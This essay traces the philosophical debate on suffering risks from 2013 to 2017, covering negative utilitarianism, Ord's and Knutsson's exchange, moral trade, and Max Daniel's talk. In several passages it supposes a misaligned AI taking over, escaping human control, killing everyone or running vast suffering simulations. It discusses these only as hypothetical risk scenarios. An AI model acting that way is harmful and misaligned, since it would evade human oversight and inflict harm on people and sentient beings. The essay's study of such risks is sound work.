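# The case for reducing suffering risks without negative utilitarianism

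## What suffering risks are and which moral views are at issue

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. People who write about them mostly have in mind a distant future in which humans, their descendants or their machines settle space, and a vast number of beings, some perhaps digital, live in severe pain. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group called the Foundational Research Institute until 2020. Most of the people who first worked on s-risks believed that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Many people do not believe that. Whether they have reason to care about s-risks, and how much, depends on what the term covers and on what their own moral views imply.

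### Suffering, extinction and existential risks

"Cosmically significant" here means significant relative to the future suffering that one expects and could do something about. This wording dates from 2019, and the older definition was absolute. In *S-risks*, a talk at a conference on effective altruism (the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), Max Daniel (2017) spoke of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far.

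An extinction risk is a risk that humanity, or intelligent life originating on Earth, dies out. Existential risk is a broader term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so a permanent world dictatorship could count even if everybody survived it. People often conflate the two. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives several examples of this from writing about AI and proposes that "existential risk" should mean mainly extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the broader sense and treats s-risks as a special class of existential risks.

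S-risks and extinction risks can occur together or separately. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives an example of each combination. An AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone and stop there, which is extinction without an s-risk. If it killed everyone and then simulated many suffering alien civilisations, that would be both. It might fill the universe with severe suffering while humanity survives, which is an s-risk without extinction. Or it might keep humans as something like pets, which is neither, though humanity would still have lost its potential. All four are existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, but some s-risks are not. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for each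 unhappy one.

In a less lopsided example, the future holds 10²⁴ lives, of which 99% are very happy and 1%, or 10²², are miserable throughout. The total comes from *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), where it is the main estimate of the expected number of future beings. Around a trillion animals die in factory farms each year, according to *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Factory farming would have to continue at that rate for ten billion years to kill 10²² animals.

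This future clearly contains an s-risk by the older definition. Whether it does by the newer one depends on which other futures one expects, since someone who thinks that a tenth of the lives in most large futures would be miserable may regard 1% as a mild case. The percentage alone doesn't determine whether a future contains an s-risk, because in a world of ten billion people 1% is 100 million miserable lives, which is terrible but not an s-risk. Many people would think the future with 10²⁴ lives very good, and would say that humanity had done very well but left a dreadful problem unsolved.

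How likely s-risks are also depends on the definition. In *S-risks*, 80,000 Hours judges it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially vastly more than there has been on Earth so far. But people often use the term for outcomes worse than human extinction, which 80,000 Hours thinks are much less likely than extinction itself. The 99% and 1% future is an s-risk in the first sense but, on many moral views, not in the second. So an argument that relies on the high probability of s-risks in the first sense cannot also assume they are as bad as those in the second.

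### Longtermism and the choice between problems

The debate about s-risks has taken place mainly among longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, eds., 2025) defines longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger version, on which the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

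They describe two ways to have such an effect. One is to prevent extinction. The other is to influence which lasting condition the world settles into, given that it will have a large population either way. The value of preventing extinction depends on population ethics, the part of philosophy about the value of bringing people into existence, because on some views nobody is worse off for never having lived. The value of improving lives that will exist anyway depends much less on that dispute. Much s-risk work is of the second kind, which helps in persuading people who disagree about extinction, but this alone doesn't make s-risks the better thing to work on.

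Longtermists usually compare problems by scale (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how little effort goes in already). Daniel applied this test to his own cause and argued that even if s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them isn't necessarily the best thing to do. Priority also depends on how likely a risk is and whether anything useful can be done about it. For example, a risk ten times as bad as extinction but a hundred times less likely accounts for a tenth as much expected harm.

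### What each moral view implies

Nearly all the disagreement between the views below is about two separate questions. The first is whether the 99% and 1% future is better or worse than an empty universe. The second is how much it would be worth to spare the 1% their misery while leaving everyone else as they are.

*Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, sorts the forms of **negative utilitarianism** by how much more suffering counts than happiness. In the strict form, only suffering counts, so the happy 99% add nothing and the empty universe is better. In the lexical form, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, so the empty universe is still better, even if the 1% had only pricked their thumbs.

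On a milder lexical view, happiness can outweigh small sufferings but not suffering beyond a certain threshold. What this view implies about the miserable lives depends on whether they are bad enough to reach that threshold. The view deserves attention because Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derived it from premises that many people who reject negative utilitarianism would find plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that, however many good lives one adds to the world, also adding enough slightly bad lives makes things worse overall.

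Mogensen also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. He uses these assumptions to strengthen the first premise to the claim that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Adding any number of happy lives together with enough slightly bad ones makes the world worse, and replacing all the slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes it worse still. So no number of happy lives, including the 10²² that the example may contain, can make up for one tortured life.

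Mogensen does not ask anyone to accept the conclusion, and a reader who finds it unbelievable can reject a premise instead. He also points out that the conclusion is about which outcomes are better. It does not by itself determine what anyone should do, and there may be separate reasons to keep humanity going.

Weak negative utilitarianism gives suffering more weight than happiness but allows enough happiness to outweigh it. Let an empty universe have value 0 and a universe of the same size with only happy lives have value 1. Suppose one miserable life lowers the value of a future *m* times as much as one happy life raises it. The mixed future, in which 99% of lives are happy and 1% are miserable, is then worth 0.99 − 0.01*m*, and turning the miserable lives into happy ones adds 0.01 × (*m* + 1).

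| Weight of a miserable life (*m*) | Value of the mixed future | Gain from making the 1% happy | Value divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | about 8 |
| 49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

If humanity will very probably survive, and its future will then very probably look like the one in the table, the last column gives the number of percentage points of s-risk reduction that equal one percentage point of extinction risk reduction. That number is 49 at a weight of 1 and falls to one at a weight of 49. Above a weight of 99, survival is itself bad.

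The weight *m* combines how intense the misery is with how much extra importance someone gives to suffering as such, and it is doubtful whether anyone can separate the two. Ord objects that happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit, so it is unclear what it means for suffering to count for more. Researchers at the Foundational Research Institute granted much the same point, writing that the line between weak negative and ordinary utilitarian views rests on controversial assumptions about measurement. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni avoids the problem by comparing people with each other. If A would accept one extra experience of kidney stones in the world for a thousand extra experiences of falling in love, and B would not, then B is more suffering-focused. Writers on s-risks call such a weight an N-ratio. They call the expected balance of good to bad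 an E-ratio, which is 99 to 1 in the example if the lives are equally intense. A weight of 49 has the same practical implications however someone arrives at it.

**Other suffering-focused views** are mostly pluralist, meaning that other things matter besides suffering. People who hold them can think the mixed future is well worth having and still regard rescuing the 1% as more urgent than making the 99% happier. DiGiovanni also mentions "minimal morality", on which we need not decide what whole populations are worth but have a responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for others. That responsibility calls for action on behalf of the 1%, whatever the population's total value.

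**The Asymmetry** is the view that it is bad to create someone whose life has more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone with a good life. None of the 10²⁴ beings in the mixed future exists yet, so the miserable lives count against that future and the happy ones do not count in its favour. Taken alone, the Asymmetry therefore ranks the mixed future below an empty universe. This does not make suffering more important than happiness in general, since the happiness of people who already exist can still count in full. Tobias Baumann (2020) notes in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* that the Asymmetry and longtermism together could be enough to justify a focus on s-risks. A related but less drastic view is that each extra happy life matters less as the number of happy lives grows, while each extra miserable life matters as much as the one before. In a population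 of 10²⁴, this view could also rank the mixed future below an empty universe.

**Symmetric views**, of which classical utilitarianism is the best known, give equal weight to happiness and suffering of equal size. If the miserable lives are as bad as the happy ones are good, the weight is 1 and the future is worth 98% of a perfect one. A classical utilitarian wants the 1% rescued, but values a one-point cut in extinction risk as much as a 49-point cut in this s-risk. If the worst suffering is ten times the size of the greatest happiness, the 49 falls to about 8, even with no special moral weight on suffering. S-risks also become a higher priority if they are easier to reduce.

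**Pluralist and duty-based views** are harder to characterize because they do not judge outcomes by a single total. Someone who values knowledge, friendship and a long human history has reasons to want the mixed future beyond the happiness it contains. Someone who believes in rights will want to know how the 1% came to suffer. In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's joy depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar, and some citizens walk away when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks that readers are responding to the wrong of using an innocent person for other people's benefit, rather than to a sense that no happiness can outweigh such suffering. His own reaction fades when he imagines the child in a far-off country, with the city's happiness no longer depending on her pain.

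If that is right, a duty-based verdict on the mixed future depends on facts that the percentages don't capture. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes a scenario in which trillions of artificial minds do forced computational labour in terrible conditions. If the 99% lived off such labour, many people would call the arrangement wrong whatever the total. If the 1% suffered from a natural process that nobody had caused, people would still have a duty to help, but it would be one duty among several.

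### Four claims about priority

When someone says that s-risks matter on many moral views, they may mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. S-risks are bad on nearly every view.
2. Reducing them deserves some resources.
3. Reducing them deserves about as much as reducing extinction risk.
4. Reducing them is the top priority.

The first claim is close to a truism. As Daniel told his audience, all plausible value systems agree that suffering is undesirable other things being equal. But other things are not always equal, so the claim wins broad support for only some ways of reducing s-risks. Almost everyone would welcome a cure for the miserable 1%, but preventing their misery by preventing the whole future is, in the table, an improvement only for people whose weight is above 99.

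The second depends on facts as well as values, because there must be something useful to do that other people aren't already doing. These facts can give even someone with a symmetric view a strong reason to work on s-risks. Suppose the first million dollars spent on a neglected s-risk would lower it by 50 times as many percentage points as the same money would lower extinction risk. A classical utilitarian with a weight of 1 would then spend it on the s-risk. The next million would probably achieve less, so the argument might justify spending some resources on s-risks but not an equal share.

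The third claim requires a weight near 49 in this example, a lasting cost advantage, or a reason that does not come from adding up welfare. The fourth claim requires even more. Baumann thinks it depends on three beliefs together: that the long-term future should come first, that avoiding severe suffering should come before other long-term goals, and that the best way to reduce future suffering is to prevent the very worst outcomes. He adds that each is a matter of degree.

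We must therefore judge any argument addressed to people who are not negative utilitarians by which of the four claims it supports. Daniel made a similar distinction in 2017, when he told his listeners that they were asking whether preventing s-risks could be the most good they could do, not whether it was good. Agreement that it is good is no evidence that it could be the most good. Baumann concluded that s-risks deserve moderate priority, and that more work on them is valuable but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. That conclusion clearly supports the second of the four claims and leaves the third open.

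## 2013 to 2016: Why the link to negative utilitarianism was a difficulty, and the first answers

Brian Tomasik, whose essays the Foundational Research Institute published, argued in 2013 that settling space would probably increase the total amount of suffering. In the summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, he adds that people who want to reduce suffering should still not oppose other people's hopes of going there. For a strict negative utilitarian, a likely increase in suffering is nearly enough to decide against space settlement, because no amount of happiness could outweigh it. Negative utilitarianism was therefore the simplest reason to care about s-risks, but this made it easy for anyone who thought the theory false to dismiss the concern too. Listeners could also reasonably wonder whether people who feared astronomical suffering would prefer no future at all.

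### The world-destruction objection

In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a happy man happier. R. N. Smart replied in 1958, in the article that gave negative utilitarianism its name, that minimizing suffering could require painlessly destroying the world. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same objection against his own moral theory in 1955, as Simon Knutsson recounts in *The world destruction argument* (2019).

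The objection is that if the right act is always the one that leads to the least suffering, then anyone who could kill everyone ought to do it, because that would prevent all later suffering. Even a violent end would involve less suffering than many more generations of ordinary life. According to the objection, a theory with that implication must be wrong. The theory would have the same implication even in a paradise where somebody will one day have a headache, since killing everyone painlessly would still reduce suffering.

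Longtermism makes the problem worse. The future of 10²⁴ lives described earlier contains 10²² miserable ones. Killing the roughly eight billion people alive today would prevent more than a trillion miserable lives for each person killed. A larger s-risk therefore gives a strict negative utilitarian an apparently stronger reason to end the world. Citing huge numbers might impress a longtermist, but it also made the people who did so look more alarming. Knutsson thinks talk of violent destruction has long served to portray negative utilitarians as dangerous fanatics.

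Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem. Their view implies that it would be right to kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing would be slightly higher, even if Earth were already a paradise. He finds this harder to defend than killing to prevent suffering, since most people accept some killing that prevents suffering, such as putting down a badly injured animal.

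Utilitarians of both kinds can also say that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best option in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, perhaps in larger numbers, and another species might evolve and settle space. Advanced AI, which Tomasik considers the technology most likely to kill everyone, might also fill space with new sentient beings. And anyone open to killing everyone would find it hard to get others to cooperate. But Knutsson rejects the defence that utilitarians should train themselves never to consider such acts, because the theory would still imply that killing everyone was right whenever it had the best results.

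His comparison answers a classical utilitarian who uses the objection to argue that her own theory is better, but it doesn't answer people who reject both theories. The practical replies, such as that ending the world would probably backfire, depend on predictions that could be wrong, and they will not be very reassuring to someone deciding whether to support work on s-risks.

### Ord's essay and the replies

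Ord endorsed the objection in his 2013 essay, which he wrote after discovering that some of his friends in effective altruism were negative utilitarians. He called the view a non-starter and said that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported it. Knutsson (2016) answered with a list of philosophers who had. For example, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist counted themselves members of "the negative utilitarian family", and J. W. N. Watkins called himself a negative utilitarian of sorts. Ord was therefore wrong about the history, though the list is too short to show that the view was popular.

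Most of the essay is arguments against particular versions of the theory. If only suffering counts, it doesn't matter whether a joyful utopia loses nearly all its happiness, leaving its people only muzak and potatoes to enjoy. If happiness counts but can never outweigh any suffering, we should reduce the utopia to that state to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn. Knutsson's own response is to deny that any experience is better than neutral. He reports that even his major accomplishments brought him mainly relief. His position is consistent, but most people will be more certain that some of their own experiences have been good than of any theory that implies otherwise.

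Ord also argues against the threshold version, on which no happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain point. He considers a series of pains running from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. Some amount of happiness, perhaps one happy year, can outweigh a pinprick. So, unless the value of happiness has a limit, some larger amount can outweigh the agony.

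"Finitely many times" can still be a very large number. Suppose that a hundred steps lead from a pinprick to the agony, and that a happy year only just outweighs the pinprick. If each pain is 10% worse than the one below it, about 14,000 happy years outweigh the agony. If each is twice as bad as the one below it, it takes about 10³⁰ happy years, far more than the 10²⁶ in 10²⁴ happy lives of a hundred years each. Ord's argument therefore counts against the claim that no amount of happiness could outweigh the agony, but it doesn't show that the future could contain enough happiness to do so.

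Knutsson adds that a threshold need not be sharp. Some people are bald and others aren't, but no single hair makes the difference. He also points out that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If happiness could never be worth more than a million units, it could not outweigh suffering that was two million units bad.

Ord's main argument applies to every version of negative utilitarianism, including the mild one that only gives suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where the units measure the effect on a person's wellbeing. Each person would gain 5 units overall. But if suffering counts three times as much morally, the exchange scores 10 − 15 = −5, so we ought to prevent it even though it would benefit everyone.

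Knutsson doubts that Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or running for a bus, are exchanges of suffering for happiness, since exercise also prevents later suffering. He also says that suffering may be worse than happiness of the same felt intensity is good, both morally and for the person who suffers. This avoids the objection, because people would then be wrong to think that the exchange benefits them. But it also turns much of the disagreement with classical utilitarians into one about how bad suffering is for people, and a classical utilitarian could accept this answer without changing her moral theory.

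Ord did not object to classical utilitarians who believe that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to do good, and he thought nearly all classical utilitarians would agree with them. He also suggested that people drawn to negative utilitarianism might actually be motivated by concern for whoever is worst off, by doubts about the value of creating new people, or by the belief that relieving suffering is a duty while adding happiness is generous but optional. Someone with any of these views could care a great deal about s-risks without being a negative utilitarian.

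Magnus Vinding put the point more directly in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (2022): giving suffering special importance is a separate belief from utilitarianism. People can combine it with rules against killing, and philosophers often have. Popper, for example, thought suffering uniquely urgent but was not a utilitarian of any kind.

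### Four reasons to give priority to suffering

Lukas Gloor had already made a similar case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). He offered four separate intuitions, any of which could lead someone to give priority to suffering while still valuing other things. This made the case much harder to refute all at once and gave more people a reason to accept it. But the intuitions differ a good deal in what someone with a symmetric view would have to accept.

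One intuition is that making people happy matters more than making happy people. Gloor imagines two planets. On one, a thousand beings live in misery and you could make them happy. The other is empty, and you could create a million happy beings there. Many people would go to the miserable planet. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, a classical utilitarian would count a gain of 2,000 on the miserable planet and 1,000,000 on the empty one. She would help the thousand only if each miserable life were at least 999 times as bad as a happy life is good. So she has to reject this intuition, unless she limits her symmetric view to people who already exist.

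Another is that nothing can make up for torture. Gloor asks whether you would rather die painlessly now or undergo a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of perfect bliss. Forty years is about 2,090 weeks, so someone who chooses death, judging only by how the experiences feel, must think the week of torture is at least that many times as bad as a week of bliss is good. A classical utilitarian can accept that torture is this bad, but not that no amount of bliss could make up for it.

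Gloor realises that some people would take the deal, but he argues that their choice doesn't settle what we may do to others. In his example, someone at the beach decides to walk over hot sand to reach the sea. He then imagines a computer that uses a tenth of its capacity to create moments of pain on hot sand and the rest to create moments of pleasure in the sea. No one who feels the pain gets to swim. Running this program is much less obviously worthwhile than taking the walk. Classical utilitarians reply that who gets the pleasure makes no difference to the total, but the example shows why many other people hesitate to trade one being's agony for another's joy.

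A third intuition is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering. Suppose a thousand monks are meditating in complete contentment in a temple that will collapse and kill them in ten minutes. You could release a harmless gas that would make them euphoric. Gloor thinks this would be nice but not important, whereas plunging a thousand slightly uncomfortable people into agony would clearly be terrible. Because classical utilitarians value pleasure, they have to say that the gas does real good. They can add that ten minutes is a short time, and that we might feel differently about taking euphoria away from monks who already had it. Gloor concedes that reversing the example in this way makes it somewhat less convincing.

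The last is the view that each extra happy life matters less than the one before, while each extra miserable life matters just as much. Gloor compares a civilisation of ten billion perfectly happy people with one a billion times larger whose members also suffer but have lives worth living. Even if each life in the larger one is worth only a millionth as much, its total is a thousand times greater, so a classical utilitarian must prefer it, though most people probably wouldn't. Gloor quotes Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in effective altruism, who compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it. Karnofsky wanted the dirt gone, but suspected that at some point making the painting bigger would stop adding much value.

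So a classical utilitarian can accept only a limited version of the claim about torture. The essay is far more useful for persuading pluralists, who can accept all four intuitions in some form without having to add everything into a single total. It also doesn't answer the world-destruction objection by itself. If happiness is only the absence of suffering, there is nothing wrong with an empty universe. The other things people value, including their own plans and a duty not to kill, prevent that conclusion, and Gloor says explicitly that suffering-focused ethics leaves room for them.

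### Cooperating with people who want something else

Tomasik's answer didn't require anyone to change their values. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he imagines two groups competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care most about large animals and the diversity of species. The two sides could agree that the welfarists will remove mainly the insects that the ecologists care least about and keep some of every species. Each side might value that guaranteed outcome at 60.

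The gain comes from diminishing returns, because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first. Tomasik notes that it disappears for someone with increasing returns. If the value of a giant happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of getting everything is better than a guaranteed half. He thinks such values are rare.

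He applied the idea to his own views on settling space. He had serious reservations about it, but he was willing to let others pursue it and hoped they would maintain safeguards against suffering in return. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), also by Tomasik, generalises this into a rule that one should help people with other values when doing so requires little sacrifice, unless they refuse to cooperate.

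His example is a fair where two rival clubs can each help with the general organising or work only on their own stall. Each club counts half of its rival's sign-ups as a loss. If both help, each scores 10, and if neither does, each scores 7.5. A club that works on its stall while the other helps scores 20 and leaves the other with −2.5. If the fair happens only once, working on the stall is better whatever the other club does. If it happens every year, a club that exploits its rival can expect the same treatment next time. Reputation is another reason to cooperate, as is the general habit of tolerance that each act of cooperation strengthens. Tomasik warns that cooperation sometimes fails, and that nobody should keep making concessions to people who offer nothing back.

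### A worked moral trade

Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) gave these ideas a more general form. Two people with different moral views can sometimes exchange actions so that each believes the world is better for it. In one of his examples, one colleague plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and another plans to give the same amount to a gun-control charity. They agree to send all the money to Oxfam instead, which they both support.

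The same can work for the future. Suppose one group is about to spend $1 million campaigning for the rapid settlement of space, and another is about to spend $1 million campaigning against it. Each group thinks a dollar for research on how to keep future AI systems from causing vast suffering does 30% as much good as a dollar for its own campaign. In the table, one unit is the good a group thinks $1 million for its own campaign would do.

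| Each group thinks its own campaign is | Value if both campaign | Value if both fund the research |
|---|---|---|
| as effective as the other's | 0 | 0.6 |
| twice as effective | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| four times as effective | 0.75 | 0.6 |

If the campaigns cancel out, both groups gain a lot from the trade. If each group believes its own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, the research has to be more than a quarter as good as that campaign, so 30% is just enough. If each believes its own is four times as effective, 30% is too little, and both will prefer to keep campaigning. The trade therefore needs a shared project that both sides value highly enough, and overconfidence in their own campaigns can ruin the trade.

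Bargaining power determines how much each side gives up. If the campaigns are again equally effective but the group in favour of settlement has $10 million, it can still move $1 million to the research in return for the other group's $1 million and spend $9 million on its campaign. Both groups would also gain from any such deal in which the richer one moves between about $0.54 million and $1.86 million, and they could waste much of the benefit haggling over the amount. Tomasik expects each side's share in a compromise to depend roughly on its chance of winning a fight, which he admits amounts to "might makes right".

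Moral trade also depends on trust. Ord distinguishes trust that the other side will do what it promised from trust that it wouldn't have done so anyway. Receipts can help with the first, as can a deposit that people lose if they break the agreement. The second is much harder to establish. Suppose that, in the case where both groups have $1 million, the opponents of settlement never meant to campaign and would have funded the research regardless. Their rivals could then have kept their own campaign and benefited from the research too, which together are worth 1.3 to them, but they settled for 0.6. People might also threaten to campaign against something just so that others will pay them not to. Ord thinks this could reduce the gains from moral trade considerably, though he doubts that it would make things worse overall, since people would stop offering such trades.

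There was little practical experience to draw on. Ord describes Repledge, a website that planned to match donations to the Democrats against donations to the Republicans before the 2012 presidential election and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any matches, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

A shared project becomes more attractive when many people can join in. Imagine a hundred people who each value a dollar spent on the project a tenth as much as a dollar spent on their own purposes. None of them will fund it alone, but if they all give a dollar, each gets ten times the value they gave up. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* develops this idea and suggests that such coordination could greatly affect how well the future goes.

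The cooperative argument mainly made advocates of reducing s-risks safer allies. It gave people with suffering-focused views a reason not to obstruct humanity's survival, even if they doubted its value. This answered the practical fear behind the world-destruction objection better than any defence of negative utilitarianism did. The argument was less effective at giving other people a reason to work on s-risks. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, Tomasik claims that compromise can get each side more than its fractional share of power would. For a side with little power, however, that may still be a small amount. People who cared mainly about suffering could expect such a bargain to bring some funding and safeguards that required few resources, but not to give s-risks the same priority as extinction.

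### Althaus and Gloor's lottery

Althaus and Gloor combined both answers in their 2016 article. They first noted that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a universe with no one in it in the same category as one full of suffering, and that people who used the term only for extinction could easily overlook how good or bad the future would be if humanity survived. They thought that under many value systems extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and they called reducing s-risks a plausible priority even on views that treat suffering as one strong concern among several.

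Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A tiny share of the tickets lead to something almost anyone would call utopia. Others lead to great happiness with some serious suffering, and the worst lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Buying more tickets is worthwhile only if one's E-ratio, the expected balance of good to bad, is higher than one's N-ratio, the weight one gives to suffering. They advised people with suffering-focused values to reduce the number of terrible tickets instead.

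Suppose that 90 tickets in 100 lead to equally good futures and the other 10 lead to terrible futures of the same size. If the terrible futures are as bad as the good ones are good, a ticket is worth 0.8 of a good future on average, so tickets are well worth buying. If the terrible futures count nine times as much, a ticket is worth nothing. On the symmetric view, replacing a terrible ticket with a good one is worth 2 good futures, two and a half times as much as buying a new ticket, and even replacing it with a blank is worth 1. Classical utilitarians therefore have a reason to care about the terrible tickets as well, provided that there are a reasonable number of them and that removing them doesn't cost too much more than buying new tickets.

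Althaus and Gloor argued that terrible futures were more likely than people thought. Some prominent effective altruists had told them privately that they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor considered this far too confident, given factory farming and the suffering of wild animals. They also argued that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. For example, if things could go terribly wrong in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 18%. They still expected more happiness than suffering, probably by a good margin, and acknowledged that processes indifferent to suffering could accidentally create happy minds as well as suffering ones.

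Althaus and Gloor were much less specific about cost. They thought it might be easier to avoid broad classes of terrible outcomes than to achieve one of the narrow range of very good ones, and that a neglected problem should offer some cheap opportunities. Both are empirical claims, so a classical utilitarian can accept them, but the article did not estimate what any particular project would achieve. Althaus and Gloor noted that their own institute was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks. This supported their claim that the problem was neglected, but it also meant that very few adherents of the many value systems they appealed to had so far made s-risks their priority.

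## 2017: The case put to a wider audience, and a reply in numbers

In 2017, Max Daniel spoke about s-risks to people new to the idea at EA Global Boston, an effective altruism conference. Many effective altruists already worried about existential risk, so he started from that concern and said little about suffering-focused ethics.

### S-risks as the worst existential risks

Daniel opened with an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror* in which people can copy a human mind onto a small device and make it run somebody's home. One copy, Greta, refuses to work, so a man named Matt speeds up time for her, and she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. One mind's misery is not an s-risk, but the story illustrates two points in Daniel's argument. A computer might contain a being that can suffer, and Matt makes Greta suffer severely just to get her to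 work, without any wish to hurt her.

Daniel then used Bostrom's chart of risks by scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad they are for each one). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. Life in a battery cage is worse for a chicken than never existing, which makes it more severe than death. Human extinction affects every future generation and removes everything of value. An s-risk could affect beings throughout the universe and would add severe suffering to the loss of value. Daniel therefore called s-risks the worst existential risks.

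This presented s-risks to people working on existential risk as already part of their subject. But Daniel had defined s-risks as the risks with the greatest scope and severity, so the title of his talk was true by definition and didn't indicate how much worse than extinction they are. Also, not all s-risks are existential risks, a clarification that has been in the published text since June 2019.

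### An argument Daniel rejected

The premise that all plausible value systems count suffering as bad gave everyone in the room a reason to want fewer s-risks, but not a reason to put them first. Daniel warned his listeners against an argument that seems to get there very quickly:

1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. So the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

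He thought that the opening premise was false on nearly any values, because it leaves out probability, tractability and neglectedness.

Someone might instead hold the premise as a moral principle, on which the worst outcomes take priority whatever else one expects to happen. Daniel mentioned prioritarianism, the view that helping people matters more the worse off they are, applied to the far future. He thought that such a principle gives a person extra reasons to work on s-risks, but that the argument still needs some facts about the risks themselves. He also said that values can give someone "substantial or even decisive reasons" to focus on s-risks, but he didn't say how strong those values would have to be, or whether an ordinary concern about suffering would be enough.

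### Probability, tractability and neglectedness

Daniel claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected his listeners to find this absurd, as he had at first, because humans can't yet travel to Mars. But people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they recall examples, so they underestimate the likelihood of things that have never happened.

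Daniel thought that two plausible technologies, superintelligent AI and artificial sentience, could make s-risks possible. Most current theories in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle, and researchers had already drawn up a roadmap for copying a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. When a listener asked why anyone should care about such a copy, Daniel replied with a thought experiment in which someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. It is hard to say which replacement would make the person stop mattering.

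Another objection was that so much suffering could only happen if somebody wanted it. Daniel agreed that anyone wanting it was very unlikely, but he described other ways it could happen. The first sentient AIs might be unable to communicate their pain, so people might create huge numbers of them without noticing it. An AI that only wants to make paperclips might run simulations of sentient beings for research, or build workers that learn through pain, as humans learn not to touch a hot plate. Suffering could also result from conflict, as it does in most wars, where the countries rarely value the bloodshed for its own sake.

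Daniel concluded that anyone who worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks has the burden of proof. That seems too strong, because in his paperclip example an s-risk requires everything that leads to extinction and further failures as well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI with the wrong goals takes over. For an s-risk to follow, the AI must also create vast numbers of sentient minds, and those minds must suffer severely. If each of these steps has a 50% chance, the probability of the s-risk is 2.5%, a quarter of the chance of a takeover. If each has a 10% chance, the probability is 0.1%, a hundredth of the chance of a takeover. Daniel gave good reasons not to dismiss either step, but no reason to put their chances at 50% rather than 10%.

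DiGiovanni, writing for the same organisation some years later, was more cautious and thought the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. This doesn't quite contradict Daniel, whose definition also covers futures that are far from the worst. Somebody asked about the relative odds in a later forum thread, *How likely are s-risks*, and one reply said there is no consensus.

Daniel claimed only that reducing s-risks is "at least minimally tractable". Some work on AI safety and AI policy already reduces both extinction risk and s-risks, though a given project may help much more with one than the other. For example, having every superintelligent AI shut itself down after a thousand years would do little to prevent extinction but would end any suffering the AI was causing. Disaster shelters might help humanity survive without making its future any better. In *Why S-risks are the worst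 existential risks, and how to prevent them*, the transcript of the talk, Daniel said another approach might be to ensure that an AI that escapes human control at least doesn't create sentient simulations. He also suggested strengthening international cooperation, encouraging concern for artificial minds and researching what would work best.

Daniel addressed the possible worry that s-risks were too strange a subject to attract funding. Ten years earlier, he said, most people had ridiculed or ignored the risks of superintelligent AI, but Bill Gates had since endorsed a book about them. On neglectedness, he counted some existing AI safety work as work on s-risks, but said hardly anyone had designed it with s-risks in mind, so there might still be easy opportunities.

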